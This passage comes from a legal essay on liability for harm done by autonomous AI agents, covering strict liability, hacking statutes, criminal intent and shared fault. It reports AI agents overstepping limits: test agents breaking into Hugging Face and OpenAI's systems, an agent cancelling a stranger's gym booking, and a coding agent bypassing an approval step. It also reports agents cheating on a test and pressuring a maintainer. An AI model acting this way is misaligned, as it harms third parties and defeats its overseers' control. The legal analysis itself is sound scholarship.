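The condition about reasonable care is another obstacle. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court refused to apply strict liability because carelessness, not the nature of the chemical, seemed to have caused the leak. OpenAI's reruns suggest that its ordinary safeguards could have prevented most break-ins. The more a claimant can show that precautions would have worked, the more the case looks like ordinary negligence.

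Whether an activity counts as common depends on how the court describes it. Courts don't treat driving as abnormally dangerous, partly because so many people drive, and using a personal AI assistant is becoming common too. Running large numbers of hacking agents with their safeguards off is a much better candidate for strict liability, since few organisations do it.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The older Restatement (Second) listed an activity's value to the community as a factor. Section 20 drops it, but a judge who values AI could reach the same result by deciding that reasonable care makes it safe enough. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

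An unforeseen route could defeat even a strict liability claim. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The court refused to hold the company strictly liable because this was not the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. If a court treated advanced AI as abnormally dangerous because of hacking, a company might be strictly liable for injuries that resulted when its agents hacked a hospital and shut it down, but not for injuries caused by an agent's bad medical advice. If the harm does come from the danger that justifies strict liability, it doesn't matter whether the operator ordered the harmful act.

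English law has a narrower rule for dangerous things that escape from the defendant's land. It comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. In the IMDA paper, some lawyers thought an agent's unexpected behaviour was a bit like an escape, but others were wary of calling an agent a dangerous thing.

### Treating the agent's act as the operator's own

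After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, a forum post titled *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposed that anyone who deploys a model be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Under this rule, the law would treat OpenAI as having hacked Hugging Face. A person who ran an open model at home would be responsible for what it did, but a company that only rented out the hardware would not. The post would also apply the rule to crimes, which raises separate questions about intent.

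A civil rule that treats the agent's act as the operator's own would avoid the main difficulty with vicarious liability, because a court would not have to find that software committed a tort. It would ask whether the act would have been wrongful if the operator had done it in person. Hugging Face might also benefit, since it could sue over a deliberate break-in rather than a careless test, and the limits on recovering financial loss are usually weaker for deliberate wrongs.

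British law has a no-fault rule for self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) uses this rule as a model for AI agents. It proposes five levels of autonomy, with liability moving from users to developers as users lose control. But agents are harder to classify than cars, because the same assistant may ask the user about every step of one task and do the next without supervision.

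One of several objections in the replies to the forum post compares AI to a dog. If a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills, but it would be absurd to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. This is a good objection to the criminal part of the proposal, but it supports the civil part.

Another reply compares AI to a parked delivery truck that rolls down a hill and kills someone. The delivery company isn't automatically liable, and a court would ask whether the driver set the brake and whether the company maintained the truck. A defender of the proposal pointed out that a tractor sent to plant seeds doesn't break into the neighbour's shed to steal some. That difference is real but doesn't explain why a careful operator should pay. A stronger reason is that the operator benefits from the agent's freedom to choose its methods, and can limit or insure against the risk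 more easily than a stranger can.

One commenter feared thousands of trivial lawsuits, for example from people whose home-built decks collapse after a chatbot gives them bad advice. Someone in the thread replied that the AI company should be liable only if a private individual who gave the same advice would be.

The proposal is hard to apply to the gym case because it isn't clear who deployed the agent. Bird ran OpenClaw, but Claude runs on servers that Anthropic owns or rents. In the thread, the proposal's defender decided a similar case by what the user had asked for. If the user asks for something innocuous and the model commits a crime along the way, the AI company is responsible. If the user asks for the crime and the model commits it, both are generally responsible. The user's request therefore determines only whether the user is also liable.

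### How the rules affect behaviour

In 1980, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared how negligence and strict liability affect behaviour. Suppose a company can check each run of its agent for $2, and the check cuts the chance of a $10,000 harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected harm per run falls from $10 to $1. The company's expected cost per run is then:

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
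| --- | --- | --- |
| With the check | $2 | $2 + $1 = $3 |
| Without the check | $10 | $10 |

The company pays for the check under either rule. But under negligence, a careful company doesn't pay for the harm that remains after the check, so it will run any task worth more than $2 to it. That includes a task worth $2.50, even though the task costs $3 once the remaining harm is included. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the full $3, so it would not run the task.

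Under strict liability, a careful developer pays less than a careless one because it causes fewer harms. This answers an objection in the IMDA paper that strict liability treats the two the same.

In practice, courts can't observe care as easily as in the example. A commenter on the no-fault post notes that a negligence rule can discourage companies from studying their models' risks, because claimants could use the results against them. Strict liability discourages such research less, because the company would have to pay with or without those results.

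Herbosch points out, however, that making developers pay for every harm could hold back useful products, because AI may bring future benefits that developers can't charge for today. Strict liability also works badly against anyone who can't pay the damages. If the company in the example had only $1,000, its average loss without the check would be at most $1 per run, so it would skip the $2 check. A large firm could exploit this by running risky agents through a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance, as with self-driving cars, is one way to prevent that.

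The rules differ most in whom they encourage to be careful.

| Rule | Care | How widely people use agents | How they word tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicarious liability | Operators gain by preventing harm. | Operators avoid tasks that aren't worth the risk. | Operators gain from clear instructions, but a blanket ban doesn't protect them. |
| Product liability | Developers gain from safer designs, but users may become careless. | Developers may raise prices to cover claims. | Users have less reason to be clear, so developers have more reason to make agents ask. |
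| Abnormally dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity gains by preventing harm. | Some companies give up the activity altogether. | Clear wording helps only if it prevents harm. |
| Agent's act as the operator's own | Whoever deploys the model gains by preventing harm. | Deployers avoid risky tasks or charge more for them. | The effect depends on whether users are liable too. |

Interface asks whether users should have to word prompts more carefully or developers should have to make agents better at interpreting ambiguous instructions. Both would help, but developers can improve every user's agent at once, and most users don't know which ambiguities are dangerous. That favours putting most of the liability on developers, as long as users keep enough to have a reason to be careful.

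The no-fault proposal would give users a reason to make vague requests. Someone who typed "cancel the first person's reservation" could be liable, but someone who typed "get me to the front of the queue by tonight" might not be, even though the second request leaves the agent free to do something worse. A legislature could fix this by making users liable for acts that their requests made likely, but liability would then depend on what the user should have foreseen, as it does in negligence.

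## Handling offences that require intent

Whether the operator ordered the harm makes little difference under most of the civil rules, but it can decide a criminal case, because many offences require that a person intended the prohibited act or knew about it. If Bird had typed "cancel the first person's reservation", a prosecutor could use the message to prove his intent. If the agent made the choice itself, there may be a prohibited act but no person with the required state of mind.

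### States of mind

Criminal lawyers usually distinguish four states of mind. The definitions below broadly follow the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. English law uses similar categories.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | The person's aim is to do the act or bring about the result. | Bird tells the agent to cancel a stranger's reservation. |
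| Knowledge | The person is aware of the relevant facts, or practically certain of the result, but may not want it. | Bird only wants a class, but approves a plan that includes cancelling a stranger's reservation. |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. | Bird has seen his agent cancel strangers' reservations before, and runs it again without an approval step. |
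| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it. | Bird never considers what the agent could do to other members, though a reasonable person would have. |

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains that most ordinary US offences require the defendant to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not that it was illegal. American courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court said wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An operator who merely fails to check the logs doesn't meet that test.

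The knowledge requirement is hard to apply when an agent misbehaves only some of the time. Suppose an operator knows that an agent cancels a stranger's reservation in 20 per cent of runs, as in Aikido's re-creation. An operator who ran it once would be reckless, but far from certain that it would cancel a reservation. Over 20 runs, the chance of at least one cancellation is about 99 per cent (1 − 0.8^20). Even so, criminal law is generally reluctant to treat statistical certainty as knowledge. A company that builds enough skyscrapers can be almost sure that a worker will die, but prosecutors don't charge it with knowingly killing someone. A laboratory that launches tens of thousands of agents could argue that it should be treated the same way.

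Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers three scenarios. If a user orders an agent to hack something, the agent is just a tool and the user has the necessary intent. If the agent does something nobody could have anticipated, intent is very hard to prove, unless the operator had ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls. If a user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking abilities, the law firm thinks the result may depend on how foreseeable the intrusion was. But failing to foresee what a reasonable person would have foreseen is negligence, and an offence that requires knowledge needs evidence of what the operator actually realised.

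### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. These are its most relevant offences:

- Under section 1030(a)(2), it is an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access, and obtain information.
- Under section 1030(a)(5)(A), it is an offence to knowingly transmit a program or command and intentionally cause damage.
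- Under section 1030(a)(5)(B), it is an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage.

The recklessness provision requires intentional access and applies recklessness only to the damage. It covers, for example, a burglar who breaks into a house on purpose and carelessly starts a fire. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor could call it reckless for OpenAI to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. But recklessness alone would not establish intentional access, just as the provision would not cover someone who carelessly lets their dog get into a house.

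OpenAI told its agents to attack target servers that it had set up for the test, which it was entitled to do. A prosecutor might argue that by telling them to hack, OpenAI intended them to access computers, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended access to Hugging Face.

Section 1030(g) lets victims sue if they have suffered a qualifying loss, usually at least $5,000 in one year. The cost of responding to an intrusion counts, so Hugging Face could probably meet that threshold. Cohen and colleagues think the section might allow claims based on recklessness or foreseeability. That seems optimistic, because the loss must result from a violation of the Act, and the violations most relevant here require intentional access. A civil claimant would still have to prove that intent, but only as more likely than not, rather than beyond reasonable doubt as in a prosecution. The section also expressly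 excludes claims for negligently designed software.

### *Morris* and *Bowen*

After Hugging Face published its timeline, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab."

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security. The program checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would block it by making their computers always report that they had one, so he had the program install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and computers across the United States slowed down or crashed.

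A jury convicted Robert Morris under an earlier version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he argued that the government should have had to prove he intended the damage. The appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that the government only had to prove he intended the unauthorised access.

Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI tried to keep its agents out of them, and that difference answers Schneier's question. *Morris* therefore covers an operator who intends an intrusion and is surprised by the damage, but not one who is surprised by the intrusion itself. Morris was convicted even though he had not picked each computer the worm entered. So if OpenAI had told its agents to break into any outside system that might help, it couldn't have escaped liability by saying that nobody had chosen Hugging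 Face.

In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, Porsche sent a remote software update to a customer's car, and the owner said the update left the entertainment unit constantly restarting. A federal court in Georgia held that the owner had adequately alleged the intent that the CFAA requires, even though Porsche had not meant to cause damage. The court was deciding only whether the claim could proceed, so the case is weaker authority than *Morris*. It also has the same limit as *Morris*, since Porsche had deliberately sent the update to the car. The case could help a claimant whose supplier deliberately sent an agent into the claimant's system, where the agent then deleted files, but it wouldn't help Hugging Face.

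### Whose access it is

Courts also have to decide who accessed a computer when an agent did so for a user. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for users. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise this, and sued. In March 2026 a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction against the assistant. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the court found that the users' permission was not enough, because Amazon had not given its own.

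On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated that injunction because it found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received navigation instructions back, while only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one accessing Amazon. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

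The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's argument could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. But Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns that if the agent can't violate the hacking law, its user still might.

The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The ruling would not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and there was no separate user to whom the access could be attributed. For someone like Bird in California, the ruling suggests that the access would be his and not Anthropic's. A prosecutor would still have to prove that he intended to access another member's reservation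 without authorisation. Perplexity's users had asked for the shopping trip, so the court did not need to consider a route the user did not expect.

### The Computer Misuse Act

The United Kingdom's equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits an offence under section 1 if they cause a computer to perform any function, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing that this access is unauthorised. Starting an agent would easily count as causing a computer to perform a function. Intent is harder to establish, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI does not appear to have had it.

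Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised, so the section has much the same gap as the American recklessness provision. Section 3ZA, which covers serious damage to things like human welfare or the economy, also requires that knowledge. Unlike the CFAA, the Act gives victims no right to sue.

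The gym booking happened in Australia, where the federal Criminal Code has a similar offence of accessing or modifying restricted data. The person must intend the access or modification and know that it is unauthorised. Bird says he learned of the cancellation only afterwards. The offence also covers only data behind an access control system, so he could also argue that the data was not restricted, because the system had no check on cancellations.

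An operator who starts innocent can still commit an offence later. If Bird had read the agent's report about the missing check and replied "keep going", any further cancellations would have been intentional. English law also sometimes punishes a failure to act. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had done nothing about a fire he knew he had started. A court might extend this principle to someone who discovers that their agent is damaging a stranger's computer and leaves it running. The principle would not cover OpenAI if, as the company says, it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after the attack had ended.

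### Innocent agency

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty as though they had done the act themselves. In *R v Michael* (1840), a woman who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need it and left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's young child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the child had followed her plan.

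Similarly, under section 2(b) of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who wilfully causes another to do something that would be an offence if they did it themselves is punishable as the main offender.

A court may not need the doctrine to convict someone who orders an agent to hack, because software is not a person and the court can treat it as a tool. But *Michael* is a useful comparison because it shows that an unforeseen route is no defence for someone who intended the harm. If Bird had told his agent to get rid of the person who was in first place by any means, it wouldn't matter that he didn't know about the missing check.

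The doctrine of innocent agency treats an innocent party's act as the act of the person behind it, but that person must have the intent the offence requires. The doctrine therefore doesn't cover a person whose agent does something they didn't foresee. Even if OpenAI's employees caused everything the agents did, a prosecutor would still have to find one who intended the intrusion.

Intent can also be missing when an agent uses human helpers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses agents that hire people through online job platforms, including RentAHuman, which exists for this purpose. Suppose a user asks an agent to recover a lost suitcase, and the agent pays a courier to collect a similar one from a stranger's porch. The courier thinks the suitcase belongs to the user, and the user doesn't know it came from someone else's porch, so neither of them intended to steal it.

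### Attributing the agent's intent to the company

One way to fill this gap is to treat the agent's apparent intent as the company's. The legal journalist Joe Patrice writes in Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* that the models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. He cites Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should understand intent functionally rather than metaphysically. The transcripts give this some support, since agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and went ahead with it.

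Companies don't have minds, but American courts convict them of offences that require intent by attributing an employee's intent to the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court even allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Attributing an AI agent's intent to a company would go further, because it could lead to a conviction when no human had done anything blameworthy.

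The rule would also require a reliable way to establish what the agent intended. Opus 4.7's answers about whether it had permission changed with the wording of Anthropic's questions, and a conviction should not depend on that. The rule would reward developers for training models to leave incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning, which would make investigations harder. If it applied to all operators, Bird could be guilty of a computer crime because of something Claude decided.

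### An offence of reckless release

The other option is to create a new offence. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. An offence based on recklessness could apply when someone runs an agent while aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will break into other people's computers, and it then does so. The prosecutor would have to prove what that person knew when deciding to run the agent, which is a more familiar task than proving what the agent intended.

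Just Security describes three cases that suggest how hard such a prosecution would be:

- Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. The jury acquitted the company.
- After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.
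- In *People v. Knoller*, a woman's dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened or attacked people and other dogs. A California jury convicted her of murder and involuntary manslaughter, though the murder verdict led to a long dispute over how much risk she had to be aware of.

The owner in *Knoller* had far more specific warnings than most operators will have, and OpenAI falls somewhere between them. Patrice thought OpenAI's test did not look criminally reckless, because the company had tried to contain the models and removing safeguards is standard in such tests. He wrote this before OpenAI disclosed that the agents had earlier broken into its own systems. Those break-ins strengthen the case for recklessness, but OpenAI made repairs before restarting the tests, which suggests that it was trying to deal with the risk.

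Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so operators could avoid liability under the new offence by not checking for risks. A legislature could reduce that problem by separately requiring developers to monitor dangerous tests. Krook would go further, making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge and creating a separate offence of knowingly bypassing an agent's guardrails. Strict liability is harder to justify in criminal law than in a claim for compensation, because a conviction also condemns the person. An offence of reckless release seems the better of the two proposals, provided it covers only serious risks and allows careful security testing.

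### Charges and claims up to December 2026

No prosecutor appears to have publicly charged anyone over the Hugging Face, Anthropic or gym incidents by early December 2026. Executive Order 14409 directed the US Attorney General in June to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack, but an executive order can't remove the need to prove intent. Techdirt reports a general consensus that CFAA charges against OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely because no human decided to break in. Techdirt adds that the lack of real damage helps the companies. That is a weaker reason, since section 1030(a)(2) requires that the intruder obtained information, not that they caused damage.

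Officials have mainly used consumer protection law instead. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in July to examine whether its safety controls and oversight broke state law. In August, 15 state attorneys general told the company in a letter that it "may have violated State and federal law" (quoted in City & State PA, 2026).

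California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state calls the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended it. It wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified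 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

A private lawsuit comes closer to testing the intent requirement. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST seeks a ban on unauthorised access rather than damages, and bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the hack. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

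LASST relies partly on California's computer crime statute, which applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. It is easier to show that OpenAI caused the access than that it accessed a computer itself, but the company must still have acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges "actual knowledge" or "willful blindness" by OpenAI's employees or officers. The public evidence for either is thin. Staff missed or misjudged several warnings, but nothing published shows that anyone thought an attack on another company was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out.

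Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites section 1714.46, California's bar on the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The section may not help LASST establish knowledge, because LASST has to prove that as part of its own case. OpenAI can deny that any employee knew about the access without arguing that the agents' autonomy excuses the company. LASST also alleges unfair business practices, and that claim could succeed even if the court finds that nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

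## Dividing responsibility among several parties

A civil court may find that more than one party was careless. In the gym case, it could blame Bird, Anthropic and the booking company, and would then have to decide how much each owes.

### Rules for sharing a loss

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns every careless party, including the victim, a percentage of the responsibility, and the percentages add up to 100. The victim's damages fall by the victim's own share. Juries usually consider how careless each party was and how closely its carelessness was connected to the harm.

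American states have different rules on damages for victims who are partly at fault. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, counts 12 states that only reduce the damages, however large the victim's share of the fault. Another 33 award nothing once that share reaches 50 or 51 per cent, depending on the state. Four states and the District of Columbia award nothing to a victim who is even 1 per cent at fault.

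These limits matter most when the victim is also the user. In February 2025, after the reporter Geoffrey Fowler logged an OpenAI agent into his grocery account, it spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission. Haykel worries that developers will often be able to argue that such users were at least half to blame. This problem doesn't arise for a stranger like the gym member, who did nothing careless.

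The law also needs a rule for what each defendant owes the victim. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim contribution from the others, in England under the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*. The EU's new product liability directive imposes joint and several liability when more than one business is liable. American states vary so much that the American Law Institute (2000) set out alternative rules in its summary of the law instead of choosing one.

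A Florida case shows several liability applied to an automated system. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot software on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph, killing one person and injuring another. The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla owed its share of the roughly $129 million loss, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled, and a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

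### A worked example

Suppose a property company tells an agent to cut the electricity bill for a building it manages. One night the agent switches off a tenant's freezers, and $1,000,000 worth of fish spoils. A jury finds that four parties were careless:

- The developer (30 per cent) had seen the model switch off equipment in tests and didn't warn its customers.
- The operator (40 per cent) gave the agent control of the building without an approval step.
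- The tool provider (10 per cent) sold control software that let the manager's account switch off tenants' equipment.
- The tenant (20 per cent) had disconnected its own temperature alarm.

The tenant is therefore entitled to $800,000. The table shows who bears the loss under several liability, and how that changes if the operator is insolvent and can pay nothing.

| Party | Several liability, everyone solvent | Several liability, operator insolvent | Joint and several, operator insolvent | Joint and several with reallocation, operator insolvent |
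| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Operator | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Tool provider | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $166,667 |
| Tenant | $200,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $333,333 |

Under joint and several liability, the tenant could collect all $800,000 from the developer, which would then claim contribution from the tool provider. Because the developer was 30 per cent at fault and the tool provider 10 per cent, they would split the operator's unpaid $400,000 three to one. The developer would end up paying $600,000, made up of its own $300,000 share and $300,000 of the operator's.

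The last column applies the rule in states where a careless victim must also share the shortfall. The three remaining parties divide the $400,000 in the ratio 30:10:20, which adds $133,333 to the tenant's loss.

Joint and several liability protects the tenant but can be hard on a minor wrongdoer. If the developer also became insolvent, the tool provider would owe the full $800,000, eight times its own share. Some states therefore apply the rule only to defendants whose share of responsibility exceeds a threshold, often 50 per cent. No defendant in this example exceeds that, so the tenant would again recover only the amount in the second column. In a state that bars recovery by any careless victim, the tenant would get nothing.

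### Where the agent's share goes

None of these percentages belongs to the agent, because an agent can't be liable. Many people blame it anyway. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to that blame. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases and divide fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the AI couldn't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

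One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the responsibility to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Moving the AI's share to the deployer would have given the deployer 55 per cent, but the participant cut the deployer to 30 and raised the victim to 25 and the user to 45. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Part of this is arithmetic, since the remaining shares have to grow to reach 100. After allowing for that, the victim or user still gained in 26 of 95 answers. In the freezer case, each percentage point moved to the tenant would cost the tenant $10,000.

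Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. A common worry is that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. When the researchers taught participants such rules, few answers crossed a threshold that changed who paid (10 of 258, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group). This is only mildly reassuring, because participants weren't told which parties could afford to pay.

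If courts treated the agent like an employee, its share of the fault would go to the party treated as its employer. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares, which brought the employer to 64 per cent, above the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint liability.

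### A method based on shared plans

A percentage records a jury's conclusion but doesn't explain how to reach it. Yao proposes a method that starts from the log of what the user and the agent did, and borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people act together. Suppose two people are moving a piano. By Bratman's conditions, they share the activity if:

- each intends that they move it together
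- their plans fit, so that each means to succeed partly through what the other does
- each adjusts to the other along the way
- each stays committed as long as the other does
- both of them know all this.

Yao doesn't think current agents meet these conditions. But by breaking a goal into steps and responding to feedback, agents imitate the conditions well enough that people trust them as they would a partner. Harm follows when the imitation fails. The framework sorts interactions into pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift, and matches each type to existing law. Collaborative planning has two forms.

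| Type | What happens | Legal comparison | Who is liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure tool use | The user controls each step. | An ordinary product | The developer, if the tool is defective or lacks a needed warning. Otherwise the user answers for their own carelessness. |
| Collaborative planning, agent acts | The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. | An independent contractor | Mainly the developer or deployer. The user shares liability if they controlled or knowingly approved the means. |
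| Collaborative planning, user acts | The AI gives advice and the user carries it out. | A professional relying on a consultant | The developer, if the system hid its uncertainty. The user, if they ignored clear warnings. |
| Autonomous drift | The agent replaces the user's goal with another. | An employee on a frolic | The developer alone, under strict product liability. |

The advice row covers cases like *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

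To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the log:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects a third party, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

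A step is collaborative planning if it is connected to the goal but unauthorised, and drift if it has no connection to the goal or serves a new final aim. The answer to the fourth question determines only whether the agent should have asked first.

The legal comparisons are looser than they appear in the table. Treating the agent as a contractor favours the operators who gave the vaguest instructions, as noted earlier. Contractor law partly corrects this, because a customer who carelessly hires a contractor known to be incompetent can be liable for that choice. An operator who has seen an agent misbehave should lose protection in the same way. The frolic comparison is also incomplete. An employee who goes on a frolic still owes damages. An agent can't owe damages, so Yao moves the liability to the developer. That may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from the frolic rule.

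### The gym and a company's coding agent

Bird set a goal, either to get into a class or to reach the top of the waitlist. Removing the person in first place served either goal, so the framework classifies the cancellation as collaborative planning. The dispute over when Bird mentioned the waitlist doesn't affect this classification. The agent should have asked first, because the cancellation affected a stranger and the agent couldn't reverse it.

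It is less clear who pays. The framework points to the developer or deployer that gave the agent such freedom. Bird ran OpenClaw himself, so he was arguably the deployer as well as the user. The framework assigns no share of responsibility to the booking company, whose missing check had nothing to do with the plan between Bird and his agent. A court would still need ordinary comparative fault to determine the company's share.

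IMDA's discussion paper describes a coding agent that fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering was supposed to approve the change but was off work in another time zone, so the agent got round the approval step and released the fix. Suppose the fix damaged a customer's data. Releasing it served the goal, so this is again collaborative planning, even though the agent bypassed an explicit control. The developer could point out that the company's approval step was easy to get round, to which the company could reply that a well-designed agent wouldn't have tried. If the company had knowingly switched on an autonomous mode after a clear warning, Yao would increase the company's share of responsibility, but wouldn't treat that choice as permission for every act with legal consequences.

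A coding agent could pass through all three types in one task. An engineer asks it to rename a variable in one file and checks each edit, which is pure tool use. The engineer then asks it to fix a billing bug, and the agent chooses how. While testing the fix, it starts mining cryptocurrency on the company's servers, which is drift. Yao anticipates such cases and classifies individual steps instead of whole incidents.

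### Reading the type from a transcript

A transcript shows who stated the goal, which tools the agent used and whether anyone approved the step. This makes clear cases easy to sort, but a transcript is much less reliable in borderline ones.

Using an agent purely as a tool requires real control over it, but a log records only that someone approved a step. An engineer who clicks "yes" fifty times without reading looks the same in the log as one who checked every command.

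Drift is harder to identify, because almost any act can serve a broad goal. Yao thinks the agent that published an attack on a software maintainer moved towards drift when it wrote the post. But the maintainer had rejected the agent's code, and the agent might have written the post to pressure him into accepting it. The post would then be an unauthorised means to the original goal. The Hugging Face agents are also hard to classify. They were trying to pass OpenAI's test, which was their task, but by cheating, and the cheating arguably replaced the task. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so classifying their conduct as drift or as unauthorised means wouldn't change who paid. If a customer had been running the agents, the classification could decide whether the customer paid anything.

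The test also relies on the agent's stated subgoals. A harmful step looks like collaboration if the agent explains how it helps the user, but like drift if the agent says nothing. The agent's silence is a poor reason to reduce the user's share of liability to nothing.

Yao accepts that the company most likely to be sued may also control the log, and suggests that courts hold missing or selective records against whoever kept them. Nobody has tested the framework on decided cases. A useful first test would be to have several lawyers classify the same logs independently and see how often they agree.

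### Other ways to set the shares

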